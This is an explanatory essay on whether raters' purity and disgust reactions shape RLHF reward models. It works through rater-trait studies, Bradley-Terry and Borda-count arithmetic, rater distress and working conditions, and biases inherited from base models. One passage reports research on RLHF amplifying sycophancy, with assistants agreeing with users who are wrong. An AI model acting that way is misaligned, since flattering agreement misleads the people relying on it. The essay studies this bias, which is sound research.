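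One comment in the dataset suggests why purity convictions might not push ratings in a consistent direction. Its writer asked whether growing American support for things like adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Majorities of raters found it offensive in the Arab countries, India and Singapore, Latin America and North America, but not in sub-Saharan Africa, Western Europe, Oceania or East Asia. This split doesn't neatly separate religious regions from secular ones. A rater with strong purity convictions might agree with the writer and not be offended, or might object to the way the comment lists such things together. Opposite reactions to different comments would partly cancel out in an average like 0.05.

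### Whose ratings a toxicity detector matches

In their 2023 paper, Davani and colleagues also compared participants' ratings with the original Jigsaw labels and with scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool that predicts how toxic a comment is. The Jigsaw labels correlated only weakly with the majority ratings from every region. Perspective API's scores matched the ratings more closely, with the closest match in Latin America and the Arab countries and the weakest in Oceania and East Asia.

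The researchers then measured how well Perspective API agreed with each participant and tested which moral values predicted this agreement. Agreement rose by 0.027 for each extra point on care. They report no such result for purity.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to tracing raters' values to a trained model's scores, though the model, Perspective API, is not a reward model. The value that shows up is care, but the match could simply reflect a general tendency to rate harshly, since Perspective API gave the comments fairly high toxicity scores and people with high care scores gave fairly high offensiveness ratings.

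### What raters wrote about images

In a study of AI-generated images, Wang and colleagues looked for moral concerns in raters' optional comments rather than giving them a moral questionnaire. Each rater scored about 50 images twice on a five-point scale, for how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark which moral foundations each comment expressed.

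Harm ratings were 0.85 points higher when the rater's comment was marked as purity, a large difference given that the average rating was around 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 in the offensiveness study, because Davani and colleagues compared people with different general convictions, while Wang and colleagues compared occasions on which somebody did or didn't voice a concern. The comment box came after the questions about harm, so a rater who had just called an image harmful may have used it to explain why. Care (0.79) and equality (0.76) had similar coefficients, so the association was hardly specific to purity.

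GPT-4o was also bad at recognizing purity. Wang and colleagues tested it on 5,000 Reddit posts that trained people had already coded. When GPT-4o marked a post as purity, the human coders agreed only 31% of the time, and it found only 20% of the posts they had marked as purity. It did much better on care, where the figures were 75% and 42%.

Many of the comments marked as purity were probably about sex. The words in image prompts that best predicted purity comments included "nudity", "naked" and "sexualised". GPT-4o marked one rater's comment about nudity in an image about early pregnancy as purity. But the form asked whether images were sexually explicit, so raters who mentioned nudity may just have been answering that question.

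Wang and colleagues counted 233 mentions of fear, while the word "disgust" appeared 13 times, but the two counts may not be comparable. The fear count seems to include synonyms, and the examples of fear include images that raters called "disturbing". Raters also wrote "eww", "yuk" and "sickening", which the researchers discuss as disgust although none of them contains the word. A comment about a secretary's clothes that began "This is disgusting" appears among the examples of anger. A fuller count of disgust would be higher, but it is unclear by how much.

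It is also unclear whether raters agreed more or less about images that drew purity comments. Wang and colleagues write that purity and care were both associated with a decrease in agreement. But they report a positive coefficient (0.04) for each and describe the outcome as a measure of agreement, which would imply an increase. Either the wording or the sign is wrong, unless they reversed the measure without saying so. The direction matters because adding raters doesn't average out a reaction that most of them share.

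Raters who work for companies might voice fewer such concerns. Raters in this study were instructed to draw on their "unique values" and personal experiences, while a company might tell its raters to set these aside. Labels can also reflect guesses about other people's reactions. On average, 79% of the raters thought the images would be more harmful to others than to themselves. A rater who isn't disgusted by something may therefore still mark it down because it might disgust others.

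### Traits of the rater and content of the request

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested how much raters' traits matter compared with what they are judging. They had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 requests to an AI assistant, imagining that it would answer helpfully and accurately. The scale ran from 0, for a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, for a request for help with trafficking children. The researchers deliberately included many borderline requests. Participants also answered questionnaires about their moral foundations, values, empathy and background.

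Raters' traits alone explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, while the content of the requests explained 27.3%. Raters reacted most strongly to concrete dangers such as harm to children, self-harm and crime. Adding traits and their interactions with content to the model raised the explained variation only to about 30%. The content of a request therefore mattered far more than who was judging it, though Li and colleagues point out that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation came from the requests.

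This study has no separate result for purity because the 21 psychological measures overlapped and the researchers condensed them into three factors. The third factor contrasted purity, tradition and respect for authority with pleasure and excitement.

The purity factor was probably a statistically significant predictor. Li and colleagues state that 10 of 13 traits were significant, but they name four that were not, which leaves only nine. All four are demographic traits, so the three psychological factors, including purity, should be among the significant ones. Purity is not among the strongest predictors they list, which were experience of online toxicity, social media use, education, gender and politics. The importance of religion, which is closely associated with purity on the MFQ-2, was one of the four traits that were not significant by themselves.

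Even if the purity factor was significant, that isn't strong evidence that raters' purity concerns affect their labels. Someone who is harsh about one request tends to be harsh about others, so one person's 150 ratings are not 150 independent pieces of evidence about that person's traits. The trait analysis allowed each request its own average rating but didn't do the same for each rater, which can make chance differences among 100 people look like effects of their traits.

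Raters seem to have fairly consistent standards of their own, which the trait questionnaires mostly failed to capture. In another part of the study, GPT-4.1 predicted each person's ratings of 50 requests from ratings of the other 100. Its average error was about 25 points when it saw the group's average ratings and about 20 points when it saw the person's own.

### A stricter test

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful comments, including D3CODE. They gave each rater and each text a separate baseline and considered up to 5,264 possible effects at once. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects toward zero, and they counted an effect only if the remaining range of plausible values excluded zero.

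In two of the datasets, no rater trait by itself remained a predictor of the labels. Earlier researchers had found effects of rater traits in one of these datasets, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that the separate baselines may explain why the results differ.

Of the four datasets, only D3CODE had scores for moral foundations. Maurer and colleagues split its raters at random into two halves and analysed each separately. Care was the only trait that held up on its own in both halves, so purity did not pass this test.

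Purity may still have an effect. Each half contained only about 2,150 people, and a method designed to discard small effects could easily discard one of 0.05. But the analysis included all six foundations, so the result fits the suspicion that purity's link with offence partly reflects care.

In a dataset that Kumar and colleagues collected in 2021, raters had also said whether they were fine with seeing each comment and whether a website should remove it. These were the only two rater characteristics that held up by themselves in all three samples that Maurer and colleagues analysed. This result doesn't show that reactions to a particular text matter more than general moral values, because the dataset contained no scores for moral foundations to compare them with. The extra questions are also close to asking for the toxicity rating a second time, since someone who wants a comment removed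 is unlikely to call it harmless. A study that asked raters how disgusting they found each response would have a similar problem, because a strong correlation with their labels wouldn't show whether the disgust or the disapproval came first.

Word counts can also be a misleading sign of disgust. In the hate speech dataset, ratings were related to the number of words that people associate strongly with smell, but when the researchers read the comments, they found that these words were mostly ordinary insults and swearing, such as "trash".

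About 40% of the effects that survived in D3CODE linked a rater's trait to particular kinds of words. For example, women may have rated comments with slurs about prostitution as more offensive than men did. A trait can therefore matter for some texts even if it makes little difference on average.

### From ratings to choices

Each label so far was a judgment of a single item, while reward models usually learn from choices between responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people do both tasks. Thirty-three people on a graduate computer science course judged 720 conversations from a dataset Anthropic collected for RLHF. Each conversation had two possible responses, and two raters judged it. In one session, they rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5. In another, they said which response was better, or that neither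 was.

Two raters making the same comparison gave the same answer 59% of the time. People's own ratings were also a mediocre guide to their choices, favouring the response they chose only 60% of the time. On a measure that corrects for chance and treats opposite choices as worse than near misses, people's choices agreed somewhat more with their own ratings than with other people's choices (0.50 against 0.40).

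Raters also disagreed about different conversations in the two tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the items that caused strong disagreement in each task overlapped by only 0.25. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item. Nobody did the same task twice, so some of the inconsistency may come from people changing their minds. The results show that a link between purity and harm ratings might not carry over to choices, but the study didn't measure morality or emotion, so it can't establish whether purity affects choices.

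The 0.05 that Davani and colleagues found is an average over many kinds of comments. It may largely reflect raters' general harshness, which would count against both responses equally and so wouldn't change which one a rater prefers.

Li and colleagues' results on how traits interact with content are more relevant to choices, because they could show whether purity makes people harsher about some subjects than others. Sexual content raised harm ratings slightly more among people who considered religion important. Its effect grew by 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of religious importance, and by 0.036 for each standard deviation of a factor that contrasted authority and power with concern for everyone's welfare. The factor that included purity had no significant interaction with sexual content. It interacted significantly only with economic harm, where one would not expect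 purity to matter much.

### The size of the effect

Purity concerns seem to explain very little of why some raters judge ordinary offensive comments more harshly than others. If people's purity scores typically varied by about one point, an effect of 0.05 would explain less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings.

But the average effect could be small even if the effect on a few items were large. If a one-point higher purity score raised ratings by a full point for one comment in 20 and made no difference to the rest, the average effect would be only 0.05. The results on sexual content show little sign of this, though they come from only 100 people and involve requests rather than answers.

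Davani and colleagues chose comments that divided raters, mentioned social groups or used moral language, while Li and colleagues chose requests that might be dangerous. None of these researchers set out to collect material that is disgusting but harmless. A rater with strong purity convictions might label nearly all of this material as everyone else does and still prefer the response that calls the dog dinner degrading, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

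## How a reaction shared by raters could reach the reward model

Suppose some raters prefer the response that calls the dog dinner degrading. The effect of that preference on the reward model depends on how many raters share it, how consistently they act on it and how the developer combines their labels. The examples below use illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones for disgust.

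### A consistent minority

Imagine that 30% of raters have strong purity convictions or are easily disgusted, and that they choose response B (the act was degrading) 95% of the time. The other 70% lean toward response A (the family harmed nobody), but not firmly, and choose B 40% of the time. If every rater is equally likely to get the comparison, B's expected share of the labels is:

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.285 + 0.280 = 0.565

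Write P for this share and d for the score gap r(B) − r(A). The Bradley-Terry formula then rearranges to:

d = ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(0.565 / 0.435) ≈ 0.26

The reward model therefore scores B about 0.26 above A, although 70% of raters lean toward A. Without the other 30%, it would score A 0.41 above B.

B wins because nearly everyone in the minority chooses it, while the majority prefers A only weakly. At these rates, B wins whenever the minority makes up more than about 18% of the pool. If the other raters chose B 30% of the time instead of 40%, A would lead very slightly. If everyone always chose the response they leaned toward, B would get only 30% of the labels.

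Groups of raters may not differ this much in practice, because purity scores only weakly predicted offence in Davani and colleagues' study. However, the dog case might divide raters more sharply than ordinary online comments did.

Many developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. If five randomly chosen raters vote, the chance that at least three choose B is:

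10 × 0.565³ × 0.435² + 5 × 0.565⁴ × 0.435 + 0.565⁵ ≈ 0.62

The gap grows to ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. Majority voting nearly doubles it by throwing away the information that raters were split.

This assumes that each panel of five is a random mix, and grouping the same raters differently can produce quite different scores. If the developer instead sent each comparison to five raters from the same group, minority panels would almost always choose B, and majority panels would choose it 32% of the time. B would then win 52% of the votes, for a gap of only 0.09.

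### A temporary shift

Similar arithmetic applies when a temporary condition affects raters' choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters working under sustained strain may come to prefer emotionally validating answers. They include a plan for testing this hypothesis but report no measured effect. They don't discuss disgust, though their equations would apply to any condition that shifts raters' choices in one direction.

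Let p₀ be the probability that a rater normally chooses B, f the fraction of labels that raters produce in the altered state, and δ the amount by which that state changes the probability. The average over all labels is:

(1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

In one illustrative case, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15. If raters normally split evenly, B's share rises from 0.50 to 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53, and the score gap rises from zero to ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12.

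The same change in the share of raters who prefer one response moves the reward scores more when raters already mostly agree. Raising that share from 0.80 to 0.83 would widen the gap between the two responses' scores by 0.20.

A δ of 0.15 looks too high for incidental disgust, given Landy and Goodwin's pooled estimate of 0.11 standard deviations. Suppose raters' judgments of the family are normally distributed, a rater chooses B whenever their judgment is harsh enough, and B wins half the time without disgust. Making the judgments 0.11 standard deviations harsher raises B's chances to about 0.54, so δ is roughly 0.04. If 20% of labels are affected, B's share becomes 0.509 and the gap is 0.035. A δ of 0.15 would require an effect of about 0.39 standard deviations.

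### Which reactions average out

Reactions can average out when they are unrelated across raters. Suppose each rater's mood is equally likely to raise or lower the probability of choosing B by 0.15 from a baseline of 0.50, and that raters' moods are unrelated. About half the labels then favour B with probability 0.65 and the rest with probability 0.35, which averages to 0.50. The share of labels favouring B in any one batch will still usually differ from 0.50 by chance. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of this share as p(1 − p)/m for m independent labels. With p = 0.50, the typical error is about 5 percentage points for 100 labels and half a point for 10,000.

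More labels don't remove a bias that raters share. If 20% of labels shift toward B and none shift toward A, the observed share settles at 0.53, and another million labels would only make that estimate more precise.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more general condition. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or what day it is, and this would include disgust. They prove that training still ranks responses by their average value to raters if hidden context adds random noise to those values, independently and with the same distribution for every response, under a mild assumption about the noise. Tiredness that makes raters equally careless about everything might come close to meeting this condition, but disgust that makes condemnation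 more appealing would not, because it favours one kind of response.

Correlation among raters is a separate issue from a common lean. Raters who share an office, a schedule and a stream of material may react alike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the effect with 1,000 raters in teams of 200, each giving one label. They assume a correlation of 0.1 within teams, where 0 would mean that teammates' labels are no more alike than anyone else's. A standard formula from survey statistics, the design effect, gives:

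1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9

These labels carry as much information as about 48 independent ones (1,000 divided by 20.9). For an evenly split question, this raises the typical error from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points. Hiring ten times as many people into the same five teams would reduce the error only to 7.1 points.

The expected shift in the state example stays at 0.03 whatever the correlation, but correlation changes the chance that a particular dataset leans strongly toward A or B by luck. It also makes a real shift of 0.03 hard to detect, because the typical error is larger.

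Nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who label preference data. Among language models acting as judges, it can be very high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. Developers who replace human raters with several models may therefore have less protection against shared leanings than the number of judges suggests.

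There is some evidence on groups of human raters, but it is hard to interpret. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts had compared the same pairs of responses. In 2,885 comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those comparisons. This might mean that each group has its own shared preferences, but with only two raters per group, it could also be chance. If every rater had an 82% chance of picking the same winner, and ties never occurred, the groups would still choose opposite winners in about 9% of the comparisons where each group agreed internally.

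Jha also found that the choice of group did not change the overall ranking of the six models that wrote the responses, because differences on individual items largely cancelled out. Jha suspects that reward models are more vulnerable to these differences because they learn from the label on each item. A bias limited to a few subjects, such as food taboos or sex, could easily go unnoticed in an overall ranking.

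### What the other responses do to the score

Raters may also compare A and B with other responses, and those comparisons affect the scores too. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

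Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change to any one score no longer makes the raters' choices more probable, and setting the derivative to zero shows that every response y then satisfies:

average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

Here z stands for the responses that y might be compared with. The right side is y's Borda count. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

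This can reverse a majority's preference. For example, a third response, C, might say the family belongs in prison. 60% of raters might rank the responses A, B, C, and the other 40% might rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Share preferring it to each alternative | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A (harmed nobody) | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.60 |
| B (degrading) | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.70 |
| C (prison) | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.20 |

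B gets the highest score even though 60% of raters prefer A to B. If the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 above A. Without C, A would score 0.41 above B. Nobody ranks C first, but including it raises B's score relative to A's because B easily wins its comparisons with C.

Majority voting would help A here. If the developer replaces each set of labels with the majority choice of all raters, the result is a different voting rule called Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. A wins two and B wins one. In the earlier example, majority voting helped B because B was already ahead in the only comparison.

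Borda count does not directly reflect how strongly anyone feels. Someone horrified by A and someone who mildly dislikes it count the same if both always choose B. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The assistant learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average strength of people's preferences from comparisons alone.

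Even if raters shared the same disgust, responses that express condemnation wouldn't necessarily win. According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, which critics say can reward blandness. If some raters recoil from one response and others resent being lectured by another, a vague answer that bothers nobody could score higher than either.

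The theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response. A real reward model uses a single network, so its scores for different responses depend on one another. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that such a model can rank responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on the right one. The theorem is therefore a guide to what the training method rewards, but an actual model's scores could differ.

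One experiment shows hidden context affecting a real reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for a model trained on both without information about which labels were which. But these raters had different instructions, which probably changed their choices far more than a difference in feelings would.

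### From scores to the assistant's answers

When developers train the assistant to earn high scores, they usually penalize it for moving too far from the model they started with. Write λ for the strength of this penalty and π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of giving response y. The best possible trade-off between score and penalty gives y the probability:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ) / Z

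Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels out when one divides the probability of B by that of A:

π(B) / π(A) = (π₀(B) / π₀(A)) × exp((r(B) − r(A)) / λ)

A change of Δr in the score gap therefore multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(Δr / λ). In the state example, Δr is 0.12, so if λ is 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of exp(1.2), or about 3.3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give this formula but no value for λ, so 0.1 is another illustrative choice.

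The table applies this penalty to the examples so far. The last column covers only responses A and B, and its values hold if the starting model gives the two equally often.

| Example | Labels favouring B | Score gap | Odds multiplied by | How often the assistant gives B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent minority, single labels | 56.5% | 0.26 | 14 | 93% |
| Consistent minority, majority of five | 62% | 0.49 | 137 | 99% |
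| Temporary shift | 53% | 0.12 | 3.3 | 77% |
| Temporary shift, using Landy and Goodwin's estimate | 50.9% | 0.035 | 1.4 | 59% |

The strength of the penalty matters a lot. With λ at 1, the assistant in the state example would give B 53% of the time, as often as the labels favour it. A weaker penalty would exaggerate the raters' preference, and a stronger one would reduce it. These figures also assume perfect optimization, which real training only approximates, and later rounds of training with other data could weaken or undo the effect.

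Evidence on a different bias, assistants' tendency to agree with users who are wrong, suggests that this last step works roughly as the formula implies. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. Agreement got the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. They then generated several new responses to each prompt and selected the one with the highest score. As the number of responses to choose from grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had averaged higher, and less often on the rest. The experiment didn't trace the scores back to raters, so it covers only the steps from reward model to behavior.

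Shapira and colleagues also work out when raters' choices would produce such a gap. If the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap depends on the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over pairs with one response of each kind, where P is the probability that the first kind wins. This average can disagree with a count of wins. Suppose nine out of ten condemning responses beat a neutral one 60% of the time, while the tenth is so vicious that it wins only 1% of the time. Condemning responses win 54% of the comparisons overall, but their average score is about 0.09 lower than the neutral response's, so a developer who counted wins would get the direction of the gap wrong.

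### The distress hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strained raters prefer answers that acknowledge the user's feelings at once, validate them without conditions, mirror them and put off practical advice. They draw on research suggesting that people treat their own feelings as information about whatever they are judging, and that distress makes people seek closeness and safety. They make five predictions:

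1. The more distressing content raters have seen, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. Affected models show this style most on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models trained with different groups of raters, working under different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts.
4. When a user is distressed, affected models offer more validation relative to coping advice or referrals.
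5. When a user mentions something like suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support instead of a stock refusal.

Only the first prediction is directly about raters, and testing it would take records that companies keep private. The others concern models' answers, which could be warm for many reasons. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a company may want an emotionally engaging product, features such as a voice may make a model seem warmer, users may read feelings into it, and system prompts or later training may change its style. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may also favour supportive answers because they seem kinder or because the raters share the user's opinion, and neither reason requires the rater to be distressed.

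The second prediction is a weak test for another reason. A sensible developer would want the model to be warmer to a grieving user than to someone asking about train times, and that alone would produce the predicted pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk instead compare their hypothesis with the alternative that a developer makes the model equally warm on every subject.

The planned pilot study won't settle the question either. It would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, a publicly available model, on 200 prompts. GPT-4o, another language model, supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3's training, so the pilot can test whether the proposed measures of style work but not whether human raters' distress affects anything.

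The hypothesis makes no clear prediction about the dog case. B scolds the user, which might put off a distressed rater who wants warmth but appeal to a disgusted one. To test for disgust, a researcher could check whether raters choose condemning responses more often just after a run of revolting prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a similar check for distress, using time stamps and the recent share of sensitive prompts instead of measuring raters' feelings directly.

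### What raters are exposed to

Exposure to disturbing material is best documented among people who label or remove harmful content, a different job from comparing an assistant's answers. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on outsourced workers who labelled text to make ChatGPT less toxic. One worker on that project read passages about parents raping children and about children having sex with animals, according to *Trauma behind the algorithm* (Ryan, 2026). Such material would surely disgust most people as well as distress them. Ryan notes that several studies have examined how this work affects content moderators' mental health, but that there is little research on data annotators.

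*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4 to 5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. Moderators reported on content they themselves found distressing, so part of the link could exist because people who already felt bad found more of the material upsetting.

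Raters of assistants' answers also come across such content. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* relays a *Guardian* interview with Rachel Sawyer, a contractor who rated the output of Google's AI products. She said she had received no warning or consent form before working with distressing material, and that her job description hadn't mentioned content moderation. According to a longer passage from the interview, quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, she had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and had panic attacks but no mental health support from her employer. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, other American data workers complain of time pressure and a lack of mental health protections. These accounts are good evidence that some raters work in poor conditions, but they can't show how common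 those conditions are or whether they affect raters' choices.

Conditions probably also vary widely within the workforce. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that underpaid Kenyan workers still do much of the work behind AI training, moderation and sex chatbots. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes another group that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. If a shift affected only one of these groups, f in the calculation above would be smaller.

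There is a little direct evidence that people's labelling changes as they work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the three. The researchers attribute this to fatigue and think the labelling had become automatic. The study is weak evidence about preference data because it had only three participants and they did not compare responses. A rater who is labelling automatically might well also react less to a disgusting story.

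Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways exposure could matter. Raters might carry distress from a safety-labelling job into a comparison task, or the prompts they compare might themselves be distressing. The public record doesn't show how often the same people do both jobs, or what they had read before making a given choice.

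## Do reward models reward purity, and where would they have learned it?

The calculations above show that a shared reaction among raters could change a reward model's scores. Many reward models are public, so researchers can check whether their scores favour purity, and a few have come close to doing so. Tracing any such tendency to its source is harder, because a reward model learns from more than its raters.

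### Words about sanctity

Developers usually build a reward model from a base model, a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 variations of the question about the greatest thing ever, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The words came from a dictionary that sorts moral vocabulary by moral foundation and lists purity as "sanctity".

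When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Gemma-based models ranked words about sanctity, care and loyalty higher than the Llama-based models did, while the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher. The Gemma-based models also ranked sanctity words higher when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the first result may not reflect a preference for purity.

A model that rewarded purity should rank sanctity words high as answers about the best thing and low as answers about the worst. The results for care followed this pattern, with the Gemma-based models ranking care words higher on "best" prompts and lower on "worst" prompts. To see what the sanctity result means, suppose a word's rank depends on a general bonus g, which it gets as an answer to anything, and a value v, which helps it on "best" prompts and hurts it equally on "worst" prompts:

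best = g + v

worst = g − v

Then v = (best − worst) / 2. If the Gemma-based models ranked sanctity words 100 places higher on both kinds of prompt, the whole difference would be in g and none in v. If the lead were larger on one kind of prompt than the other, some of the difference would be in v, so the result doesn't rule out a preference for purity, but it gives little reason to infer one.

A general bonus for sanctity words could have a mundane cause, such as word frequency. In their 2025 study of one-word answers, Christian and colleagues found that reward models don't score "best" and "worst" as opposites. Many words score badly as answers to both, and a few score well on both. Common words also tend to score higher. For "the worst thing ever", this was true of eight of the ten models even after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was. A word's frequency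 in English is the same for every model, so it alone can't explain a gap between Gemma and Llama. But the two base models were trained on different text, and sanctity words may have been more common in one model's training text.

The 2026 study also left out the words closest to disgust. The dictionary has separate lists of words for upholding and violating each foundation, and the study used only the upholding lists. Words for filth and degradation would be a better test.

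### What comes from the base model

Raters may not have caused the lead on sanctity words. In 2025, Christian and colleagues noticed that one reward model built on Gemma gave its top scores to forms of "love", while one built on Llama preferred "freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

The 2026 study then tested words about communion (relationships with others) and agency (individual goals). Gemma-based reward models favored communion and Llama-based ones favored agency, and the pattern reversed on "worst" prompts, as expected if the difference is in v. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of Gemma and Llama themselves, even in versions without any preference training, so it can't have originated with raters comparing chat answers.

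The researchers also measured the lean with the formula for training an assistant against a reward model. Solved for the score, that formula becomes:

r(y) = λ × ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant

Normally π₀(y) and π(y) are the same assistant's probabilities of answering y before and after training. Christian and colleagues used Gemma's probability for π₀(y) and Llama's for π(y), which gives the reward model that would in theory turn Gemma into Llama. They then weighted the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) by the average of the two probabilities, because words that neither model would use can produce huge ratios. As an answer for the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and those ten words got the highest weighted scores. Researchers could cheaply run the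 same comparison on sanctity words, because it requires no raters.

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical preference data and settings, and saved a copy after every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two in agency and communion was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then levelled off without closing. When they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 for the gap to fade.

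Even a large amount of preference data may not always remove these differences. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, leaned toward communion even more than Gemma's, and they still differed from the others at the largest amount of data. Another developer's pair of reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, but the developer's method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

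Nobody has repeated these experiments with sanctity words, and purity might fade faster or slower than agency and communion. But if it behaves similarly, a developer who collected 30,000 comparisons from raters with no purity convictions could still end up with a reward model that favours purity, because the preference came from the base model. A base model without that preference could also mask one among the raters. A purity score for a finished reward model therefore reveals little about the people who labelled its data.

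Base models do at least distinguish purity from other moral concerns. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about each moral foundation and recorded their internal activity. From the averages, they calculated a direction in that activity for each foundation. Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation lay further along its direction than comparison posts did. This held for all five foundations in all seven base models, though the separation was sometimes slight. The clearest of the 35 results was for sanctity (purity), in a Qwen model.

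This shows that a model could reward purity, but not that any model does, since a model would need the same distinction to penalize purity. Later training made sanctity stand out more in a Mistral model but made all five foundations stand out less in a Qwen model. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that the moral profiles of finished chat models also differ from one another.

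### Measuring what an answer is rewarded for

Single words are very different from response B, which explains in sentences that the family's dinner was degrading. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure for whole answers called "feature imprint", which estimates how many points a feature adds to an answer's score when the other features stay the same.

They used an Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of responses and a public reward model trained on it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo marked each conversation for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and sexually explicit content. The researchers then fitted a regression:

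score = prompt effect + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if it doesn't, and its β is the imprint. For harmlessness, β was 2.09, on a model whose scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. It was −0.85 in an earlier version of the reward model that had not yet been trained on the Anthropic data. Comparing the two versions helps separate what a dataset taught a reward model from what the model already rewarded, which the one-word tests don't do.

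None of the 19 features was purity. The nearest was sexually explicit content, which the reward model penalized. Raters' beliefs about purity could contribute to that penalty, but so could ordinary instructions to avoid harmful or inappropriate answers. Christian and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' rankings of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts with rankings by users of a public website. The users ranked "human sexual activity" 45th, while the models ranked it 5,913th on average. The website's users are not a representative sample and may differ greatly from paid raters. Still, a gap that large suggests the models' low scores reflect something besides ordinary people's dislike of the subject, and the researchers suspect harmlessness training.

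To apply the method to purity, researchers could mark whether each answer calls something degrading, unclean or unnatural. The prompt effect is helpful here because responses A and B answer the same question about the dog. It cancels when one subtracts A's score from B's, so the revolting story itself drops out:

r(B) − r(A) = β₁ × (feature₁ in B − feature₁ in A) + β₂ × (feature₂ in B − feature₂ in A) + … + error

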